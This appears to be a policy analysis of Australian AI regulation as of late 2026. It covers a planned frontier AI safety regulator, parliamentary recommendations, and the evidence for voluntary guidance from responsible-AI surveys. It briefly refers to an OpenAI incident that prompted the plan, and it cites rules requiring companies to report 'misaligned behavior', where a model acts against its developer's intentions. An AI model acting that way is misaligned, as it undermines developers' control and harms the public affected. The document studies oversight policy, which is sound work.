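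The parliamentary committee was the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which parliament had created in August. According to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026), the committee's remit covered nearly everything to do with AI, from productivity and skills to copyright and national security. The committee sent Albanese early advice in October. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reported that it wanted independent experts placed inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. It also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training those models in Australia. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the inquiry that the company would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents.

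### The November plan for a safety regulator

On 10 November the government announced that it would create an AI safety regulator. The new rules would apply to all frontier AI companies that want to operate in Australia, according to *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. Companies would have to keep their models secure throughout development and deployment, identify and manage serious risks, and quickly notify the government of incidents, including "misaligned behavior", in which a model acts against its developer's intentions.

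The AI Safety Institute would assess the models, and the regulator would enforce the rules. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that companies could face "significant penalties" for breaching their safety duties, refusing independent checks or failing to report incidents quickly. The government had not said how large the penalties would be.

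On the same day, the government published 18 recommendations from its review of the Medicare incident and accepted all of them. One was to consider changes to the criminal law, including a "failure to prevent" offence. A company would commit this offence if it developed a model that did something harmful and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent that harm. The government has agreed only to consider the offence. ABC News reported that it was unclear whether the Medicare breach had broken any Australian law.

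The joint committee then delivered its final report, with more than 40 recommendations. Its proposals ranged from a safety regulator to payments for copyright holders, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*, published on 24 November. Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute* reports that the committee also supported training advanced models in Australia, with conditions on the companies that do it. These remain recommendations to the government.

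### Whom the old and new duties would bind

The 2024 proposal and the November 2026 plan are both "mandatory", but in 2024 the government focused mostly on how risky a particular use of AI was, whereas in November 2026 it focused on how capable the model was and who had built it.

| | Mandatory guardrails, September 2024 | Frontier duties, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who would have duties | Developers and deployers of AI in high-risk settings; developers of general-purpose models | Frontier AI companies that want to operate in Australia |
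| Who or what would check compliance | Conformity assessments | Independent assessments by the AI Safety Institute |
| Reporting incidents to the government | Not one of the ten duties | Required, and quickly |
| Enforcement | Depended on the legal option | A new safety regulator |
| Status in early December 2026 | Never legislated | Announced, with legislation expected in 2027 |

OpenAI would probably have had duties under both the 2024 proposal and the November plan. The hospital with the AI triage system and the small company that sold it the system would have had duties only under the 2024 proposal. Most Australian businesses that use AI are deployers, and they are the main audience for the network and the centre's guidance. The November plan gives them no new duties unless they also develop frontier models. They might benefit if the models they buy become safer, but they would still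 choose whether to follow the centre's advice on testing, oversight and complaints.

The 2024 duties would also have fitted the Medicare incident poorly. The monitoring duty applied once an organisation had deployed a system, but OpenAI's researchers were using an internal model. The transparency duty covered other organisations in the supply chain, and Services Australia was neither a supplier nor a customer. The duty to keep AI under human control might have applied, depending on how the final law treated internal research. None of the ten duties would clearly have required OpenAI to tell the government what had happened, which was one of Albanese's main complaints.

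The Office of AI and the AI Safety Institute exist, and the institute is testing models. Laws on privacy, consumer protection and online safety already apply to AI, and sharing sexually explicit deepfakes without consent is already a crime. The Australian Standards for AI, the frontier duties, the regulator's powers and the digital duty of care still need legislation.

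## Is voluntary guidance enough? The argument and the evidence

Since the government dropped the mandatory guardrails, most Australian businesses that use AI have had to work with the centre's guidance, the network's teaching and the general law. Defenders of this approach rarely set out their whole argument in one place. Pieced together from separate documents, it has four premises:

1. Organisations want to use AI responsibly but lack practical help.
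2. Clear guidance changes what they do.
3. Existing law covers the serious harms that remain.
4. New binding rules would cost more than they prevent.

The argument depends on all four premises. The evidence that businesses want help is fairly good, but the evidence for the other three is much weaker.

### Do businesses lack help or motivation?

The National AI Centre's *AI adoption insights* (2026), which draws on monthly surveys of at least 400 small and medium-sized businesses, called for "practical, accessible guidance that meets businesses where they are". Similarly, when the Human Technology Institute joined the network in 2023, it wrote that organisations using AI "urgently need support" with strategies, tools and internal policies.

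Businesses also say they see the point of using AI responsibly. In Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025), a survey sponsored by the centre, 54 per cent of organisations said the benefits of building a responsible AI system outweigh the costs, and 2 per cent said the opposite. Actual support is probably lower, because few managers would say in a survey that responsibility isn't worth the money.

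A lack of help doesn't explain everything, though. Only 25 per cent of the organisations had clearly designated roles for responsible AI use. Creating such a role takes a management decision rather than technical knowledge, and the 2024 standard had included an accountable owner in its first guardrail.

For the following year, 27 per cent of the organisations rated data governance a very high priority, compared with 19 per cent for letting people contest AI results and 18 per cent for consulting the people affected. These modest differences suggest that organisations care a little more about protecting themselves than about giving outsiders a say.

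### What the Responsible AI Index measured

Fifth Quadrant surveyed 418 organisations online between 2 April and 5 May 2025. The respondents ran or strongly influenced AI strategy at organisations with at least 20 employees that were using AI or introducing it. The survey therefore left out the smallest businesses, which are among those that most need simple guidance.

The index scores organisations on 45 practices in five areas, such as fairness and transparency. An organisation gets two points for each practice it has implemented, one for each it plans to implement, and none otherwise. Each area then counts for 20 points out of 100. This scoring is generous to organisations that have plans but have not acted on them. An organisation that planned every practice and had implemented none would score 50, enough to put it in the second-highest category, "Implementing".

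The previous edition, Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2024* (2024), used the same categories but scored fewer practices.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations surveyed | 413 | 418 |
| Practices scored | 38 | 45 |
| Average score | 44 | 43 |
| Emerging (0–24) | 16% | 17% |
| Developing (25–49) | 48% | 48% |
| Implementing (50–69) | 28% | 23% |
| Leading (70–100) | 8% | 12% |
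| Had a way to put things right for people harmed | 30% | 30% |
| Had assessed vendors' performance claims | 18% | 21% |

Fifth Quadrant reported the growth of the leading group as "+4%", meaning four percentage points, which is a relative increase of half. However, the "Implementing" group shrank by five points, so the share of organisations scoring at least 50 fell from 36 to 35 per cent. The leading group was also small, with 33 organisations in 2024 and 50 in 2025. Even if both samples had been random, the margin of error on the change would be about four points either way, so the real increase could be close to zero.

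The 2024 edition also reported that 78 per cent of organisations agreed with statements about their own ethical performance, but only 29 per cent had implemented relevant practices. Fifth Quadrant finished that survey in April 2024, more than four months before the centre published the 2024 standard, so the gap is not evidence that the standard failed.

Both numbers are averages. Fifth Quadrant took eight statements, one for each of Australia's AI ethics principles, and matched each with a relevant practice. The size of the gap depends on which practices it chose. For transparency, it chose public reporting on an AI system's abilities and limits, which 29 per cent had done. If it had chosen telling customers and staff about the use of AI, the figure would have been 46 per cent.

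The same problem affects the largest gap in Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025 Executive Summary* (2025). It reports that 58 per cent of organisations were highly confident about human control of their AI, while 23 per cent had specific controls suited to autonomous or self-learning systems, a gap of 35 points. But 37 per cent had a way for people to intervene in AI decisions, which is closer to what the confidence question asked about. Using that figure, the gap is 21 points, which is still large.

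Firms with 20 to 99 employees scored 40 on average in 2025, compared with 47 for organisations with at least 1,000. Fifth Quadrant did not publish confidence ratings by firm size, so the index can't show whether smaller firms have become less confident.

There seems to be no 2026 edition of the index, as Fifth Quadrant's *Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025) page still presented the 2025 edition as the latest in September 2026. Fifth Quadrant's *Most Australian AI has no safety net* reports results from an online self-assessment tool. Nearly 250 organisations completed the assessment and averaged 44, which the company called "a fair reading of the national picture" because the 2025 survey had produced 43.

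That is too generous, because these organisations chose to assess themselves and their scores were much more spread out: 31 per cent were in the lowest category and 21 per cent in the highest, compared with 17 and 12 per cent in the survey. The averages match because the extra organisations at each end roughly cancel out.

### Why the surveys cannot show that guidance worked

About a third of organisations in the 2025 survey said they had the 2024 standard in place. The share was 64 per cent in the leading category and 14 per cent in the lowest. Fifth Quadrant found a similar pattern in the benefits organisations reported from AI standards in general, and concluded that this pattern demonstrated the "standard's effectiveness in driving both responsible practices and superior business results".

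The survey can't show that adopting the standard improves an organisation's AI practices. A company with a large compliance team may adopt the standard and also test its AI carefully, without the first causing the second. Organisations that had used AI for at least four years also scored higher than newer users (54 against 42). Some of the link between adoption and scores is built into the index, because Fifth Quadrant revised its list of practices to match the standard, so organisations get points for following it.

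Measuring the guidance's effect requires an estimate of what similar organisations would have done without it. Comparing 2024 with 2025 doesn't provide one, because both the list of practices and the mix of organisations changed. Organisations in Victoria and Tasmania, for example, made up 24 per cent of the sample in 2024 and 37 per cent in 2025. The one-point fall in the average score doesn't prove that the guidance failed either. More of the AI users in 2025 were fairly new to the technology, and the average might have fallen further without the standard.

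The centre could run a much better test by inviting businesses to apply for coaching through the network, choosing half of them at random to receive it first, and having an outsider check both groups' AI inventories and test records a year later. If the coached businesses did better, the coaching would be the likely reason. The index has no separate results for businesses that took part in the network, so it can't provide even a rough comparison.

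### Does existing law cover the serious harms?

The Productivity Commission's *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025) gives the most detailed defence of existing law. The Commission, an independent body that advises the government on economic policy, argued that AI mostly makes familiar harms, such as fraud and discrimination, easier to carry out or more common. A law against discrimination in hiring should apply whether or not the employer uses AI. A rule written only for AI may miss the same harm when it has another cause, and may become outdated as technology changes.

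The Commission's best example is sexually explicit deepfakes. In 2024 Parliament made it a crime to share sexual images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or fake. The law targets the harm, however the image was made. But Parliament had to change the law, so the example supports technology-neutral rules better than it supports the claim that existing law was enough.

In fact, the Commission's position was more careful than the third premise. It wanted each agency to carry out a "gap analysis", a review of how AI increases the risk of harm in its area and whether current law deals with it. Gaps can take several forms:

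- AI may create a harm that no law covers.
- A law may cover the harm but not clearly apply when AI is involved.
- The law may apply, but AI may make breaches so common that enforcement cannot keep up.
- It may be too hard to prove who is legally responsible.

Government bodies have already found some gaps in existing law. Treasury found that the definition of "manufacturer" in consumer law may need changing to make clear which companies in an AI supply chain owe duties to customers. The medicines and medical devices regulator considered the law it administers "largely appropriate", but found similar problems with definitions.

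Other experts were less reassuring during the 2024 consultation on mandatory guardrails. The corporate regulator, ASIC (2024), which enforces some of the existing laws, acknowledged "likely gaps and uncertainties" in how those laws apply to AI. The Law Council of Australia (2024), in *Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-risk Settings*, warned of harms that "may not be adequately remediable" under current rules. Angus, Bailo and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, went further and argued that neither the laws nor the systems for enforcing them were fit for purpose.

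The Productivity Commission and its critics agree that someone should look for gaps in existing law, but they disagree about what should happen in the meantime. In its interim report of August 2025, the Commission asked the government to pause the mandatory guardrails until the reviews were complete, Capital Brief reported. Davis, Sacher and Santow (2025) replied for the Human Technology Institute, in *Submission to the Productivity Commission*, that reviewing all of Australian law would take far too long. They wanted a quick review of the worst risks, alongside work on a framework law with default definitions and duties that other laws could depart from.

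The Commission answered that rules designed before the reviews might duplicate existing ones. This is a good reason to do the reviews first, but not evidence that the law is adequate. In its final report of 10 December 2025, the Commission still urged agencies to start the missing reviews "immediately". The government had decided eight days earlier to rely mainly on existing law, and so had accepted the third premise before anyone had finished checking it.

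### Would binding rules cost more than they prevent?

Not all industry associations rejected binding rules in 2024. The Australian Information Industry Association's *Submission on Proposals for Mandatory Guardrails for High-Risk AI Settings* (2024) supported clear, risk-based regulation that left room for innovation. Ai Group, an employers' group, was more worried about costs. Its *Submission Response to the Proposals Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI* (2024) called on the government to protect the public "without imposing undue burdens on companies, especially SMEs" (small and medium-sized businesses).

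The Productivity Commission objected to the mandatory guardrails for three reasons. The government had not considered whether existing or technology-neutral laws could handle the risks. It would have treated general-purpose models, possibly including everyday chatbots, as high-risk. The guardrails also regulated processes, such as testing, instead of outcomes, so they "do not directly prevent harm".

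The last objection is a problem for supporters of voluntary guidance, because the voluntary guardrails contain almost the same processes. The Commission called them "well-suited to their existing role as voluntary guidelines", especially for smaller businesses without formal risk management procedures. If voluntary testing helps a company, testing required by law can help too. The Commission's argument about duplication was stronger. A medical device company that already has to test its products gains little from a second set of testing rules, but still has to pay to comply with them.

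The Commission cited research on the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, to show how expensive regulation can be. In one survey, firms with at least 5,000 employees spent more than US$3 million on average to adapt to the law. Other studies found that European firms reduced their data storage by 26 per cent relative to American ones, and that the law halved the number of new apps entering the market.

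These are serious costs, but the GDPR applies to most organisations that handle personal data in Europe, whereas the guardrails would have covered high-risk uses and general-purpose models. The studies also provide little evidence about the harms the GDPR prevented.

Davis and colleagues made a similar complaint about the Commission's interim report. It put the economic gain from AI at $116 billion over ten years but gave no comparable estimate for the harms. They suggested estimating the harms from how widely organisations use AI for important decisions, how often it fails or someone misuses it, and how much damage results. A full comparison needs two more numbers:

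*Net benefit of a rule = (expected harm × share of that harm the rule prevents) − cost of complying with and enforcing the rule*

Neither side has estimated what share of harm the guardrails would prevent, and the examples from Davis and colleagues don't provide an estimate. They put the possible extra cost of AI-driven scams at about $500 million a year, roughly a quarter of Australia's annual scam losses. But scammers already break the law, so they are unlikely to follow guardrails.

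Davis and colleagues' better example is Robodebt, an automated government scheme that wrongly told welfare recipients they owed money. The government expected the scheme to save $1.7 billion over five years but instead paid $2.4 billion to those affected. Davis and colleagues acknowledged that Robodebt used a crude algorithm rather than AI. Robodebt still shows what can happen when an organisation automates decisions without proper testing or an effective way to challenge them.

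Businesses also say that uncertainty about future rules discourages investment. In 2025 the AIIA told the Productivity Commission about a "wait-and-see effect". But the government could have reduced that uncertainty by adopting clear rules as well as by dropping the proposed ones. When the proposals came out in September 2024, AIIA (2024) had itself urged the government to introduce mandatory guardrails before the next election.

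The fourth premise could still be true for some rules, particularly those that repeat existing duties, but no one has shown this for the guardrails as a whole.

### What happens when a company ignores the guidance

Reset.Tech Australia's *Response to the Safe and Responsible AI in Australia discussion paper* (2023) contains the bluntest case against voluntary rules. The policy group wrote that voluntary and co-regulatory approaches "do not work". (In co-regulation, an industry drafts a code and a regulator decides whether to accept it.)

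Reset.Tech drew its evidence from earlier attempts to regulate online platforms. The companies with the most to change could stay out of Australia's voluntary code on misinformation. Only eight companies had signed it, and Telegram and BitChute, which Reset.Tech considered known sources of disinformation, were not among them.

The online safety codes went badly for a different reason. Industry drafted them, and the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, sent them back because they did too little to protect the public. Industry tried again, and the regulator accepted six codes and rejected two. Reset.Tech argued that the process had used up time and money while people remained unprotected.

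A warehouse company has less reason to resist AI guidance than a social media platform has to resist rules about its main business. Still, careless companies probably opt out of voluntary AI guidance too. In the index, the organisations with the fewest responsible practices were also the least likely to have adopted the 2024 standard, which fits this pattern. But many of them may be new to AI rather than careless, and the network has the best chance of helping those that are new.

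Fifth Quadrant also found that organisations with more high-risk uses tended to have more safeguards. Those with at least six of ten listed uses, such as recruitment and AI agents, scored 58 on average, while those with fewer than two scored 34. This is encouraging, but even in the riskiest group only 49 per cent regularly carried out rigorous testing, and a voluntary system does not require the rest to do so.

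The best reply to Reset.Tech is the centre's 2024 argument that guidance can prepare companies for later laws. That argument is weaker now that the government plans no general AI duties for most deployers, though good records would still help a business comply with a new privacy or consumer rule.

A mandate doesn't guarantee good compliance. Federal agencies have had to publish statements about their use of AI since February 2025, but ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) reports that many were difficult to find or not very informative. A binding rule needs someone to check compliance and act on failures.

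### What a person harmed by AI can do

If a company ignores the centre's guidance and has no complaints process, a person harmed by its AI can't sue it for that. A job applicant unfairly rejected by a recruitment system may have a claim under discrimination law, but she first has to find out that the employer used AI, and then show that the system treated her unlawfully.

The Human Technology Institute (2024) considered both enforcement by regulators and a new right to sue in its submission on the mandatory guardrails. In 2025 Davis and colleagues proposed that the law should presume that whoever is responsible for a decision made with AI is liable for its effects. An employer could try to rebut the presumption, but it could not avoid responsibility just by pointing to a complicated system bought from someone else.

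Defenders of voluntary guidance can reply that it doesn't take away existing rights, and that a good complaints process is faster and cheaper than going to court. This is fair where such a process exists, but in both 2024 and 2025 only 30 per cent of surveyed organisations had a way to put things right when AI harmed a member of the public.

### Did industry have too much influence?

Reset.Tech was also concerned about who writes the rules. It cited a December 2022 poll of 1,502 adults in which only 21 per cent trusted the social media industry to write its own codes. By contrast, a government body wrote the centre's guidance with substantial help from research institutes, though industry still had several ways to influence it.

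The AIIA, a founding partner of the network, described itself as "an active participant" in the temporary expert group that the Department of Industry, Science and Resources consulted when developing the proposed guardrails. The association therefore had good access to the process, but that does not show that it weakened the proposals. Its call for the government to adopt them quickly suggests that it was happy with binding rules at the time.

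The 2025 guidance reflects industry's wishes most clearly in its shorter, simpler text. Cutting detail may have weakened the guidance, but it may also have made small businesses more likely to read it.

The centre also consulted outside industry, since the network partners it credited in the 2024 standard included the consumer group Choice. One consumer group does little to balance several business associations, but its inclusion means the network is not purely an industry body.

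The partners also disagreed among themselves. In the Productivity Commission's 2025 inquiry, the AIIA and the Tech Council of Australia favoured delaying mandatory rules until the gap analyses were complete. The Governance Institute of Australia was among those who disagreed, and the Human Technology Institute wanted to work on the rules and the analyses at the same time. So if industry persuaded the government to drop the guardrails, it did not do so through a united network.

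A change of minister may explain more. Henry Fraser, a legal scholar at the Queensland University of Technology, noted in July 2026 that Ed Husic had driven the proposal and that it "evaporated" after Tim Ayres replaced him in May 2025.

### Criticism of the policy and of the network

Fraser argued that most of the AI safety priorities ministers had announced that month were old commitments under a new name. The government had promised a second round of privacy reform in 2024, and a royal commission had recommended a framework for automated government decisions in 2023. He also criticised the government for relying on existing laws without acknowledging that its own consultation had found them inadequate. He thought the AI Safety Institute's budget of $29.9 million over four years was far too small for its job.

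Fraser was more hopeful about the digital duty of care, which could require AI companies to prevent foreseeable harm in many situations. The government has since gone further than its July announcement, with a November plan for a regulator and independent checks of frontier models. The plan addresses part of Fraser's complaint about weak powers, but it does little to hold deployers accountable, which he also wanted.

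These are all criticisms of government policy. Fraser's article did not mention the network, and Reset.Tech's case against voluntary codes did not discuss it. The Human Technology Institute, which was a partner in the network, welcomed it at the launch as "an important step", while its co-director Nicholas Davis called for laws that are "clearly expressed and vigorously enforced". The institute saw no conflict between teaching businesses and regulating them. It again asked for a combination of "hard and soft law" in UTS's *HTI welcomes the Govt's interim response to AI consultation*, published after the government's January 2024 response.

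Very little published criticism is about the network itself, apart from Brookes' remark about the missing consumer and worker groups. This is more likely because outsiders have had little to examine than because people approve of the network. The centre's page about the network doesn't say what member businesses have changed because of it.
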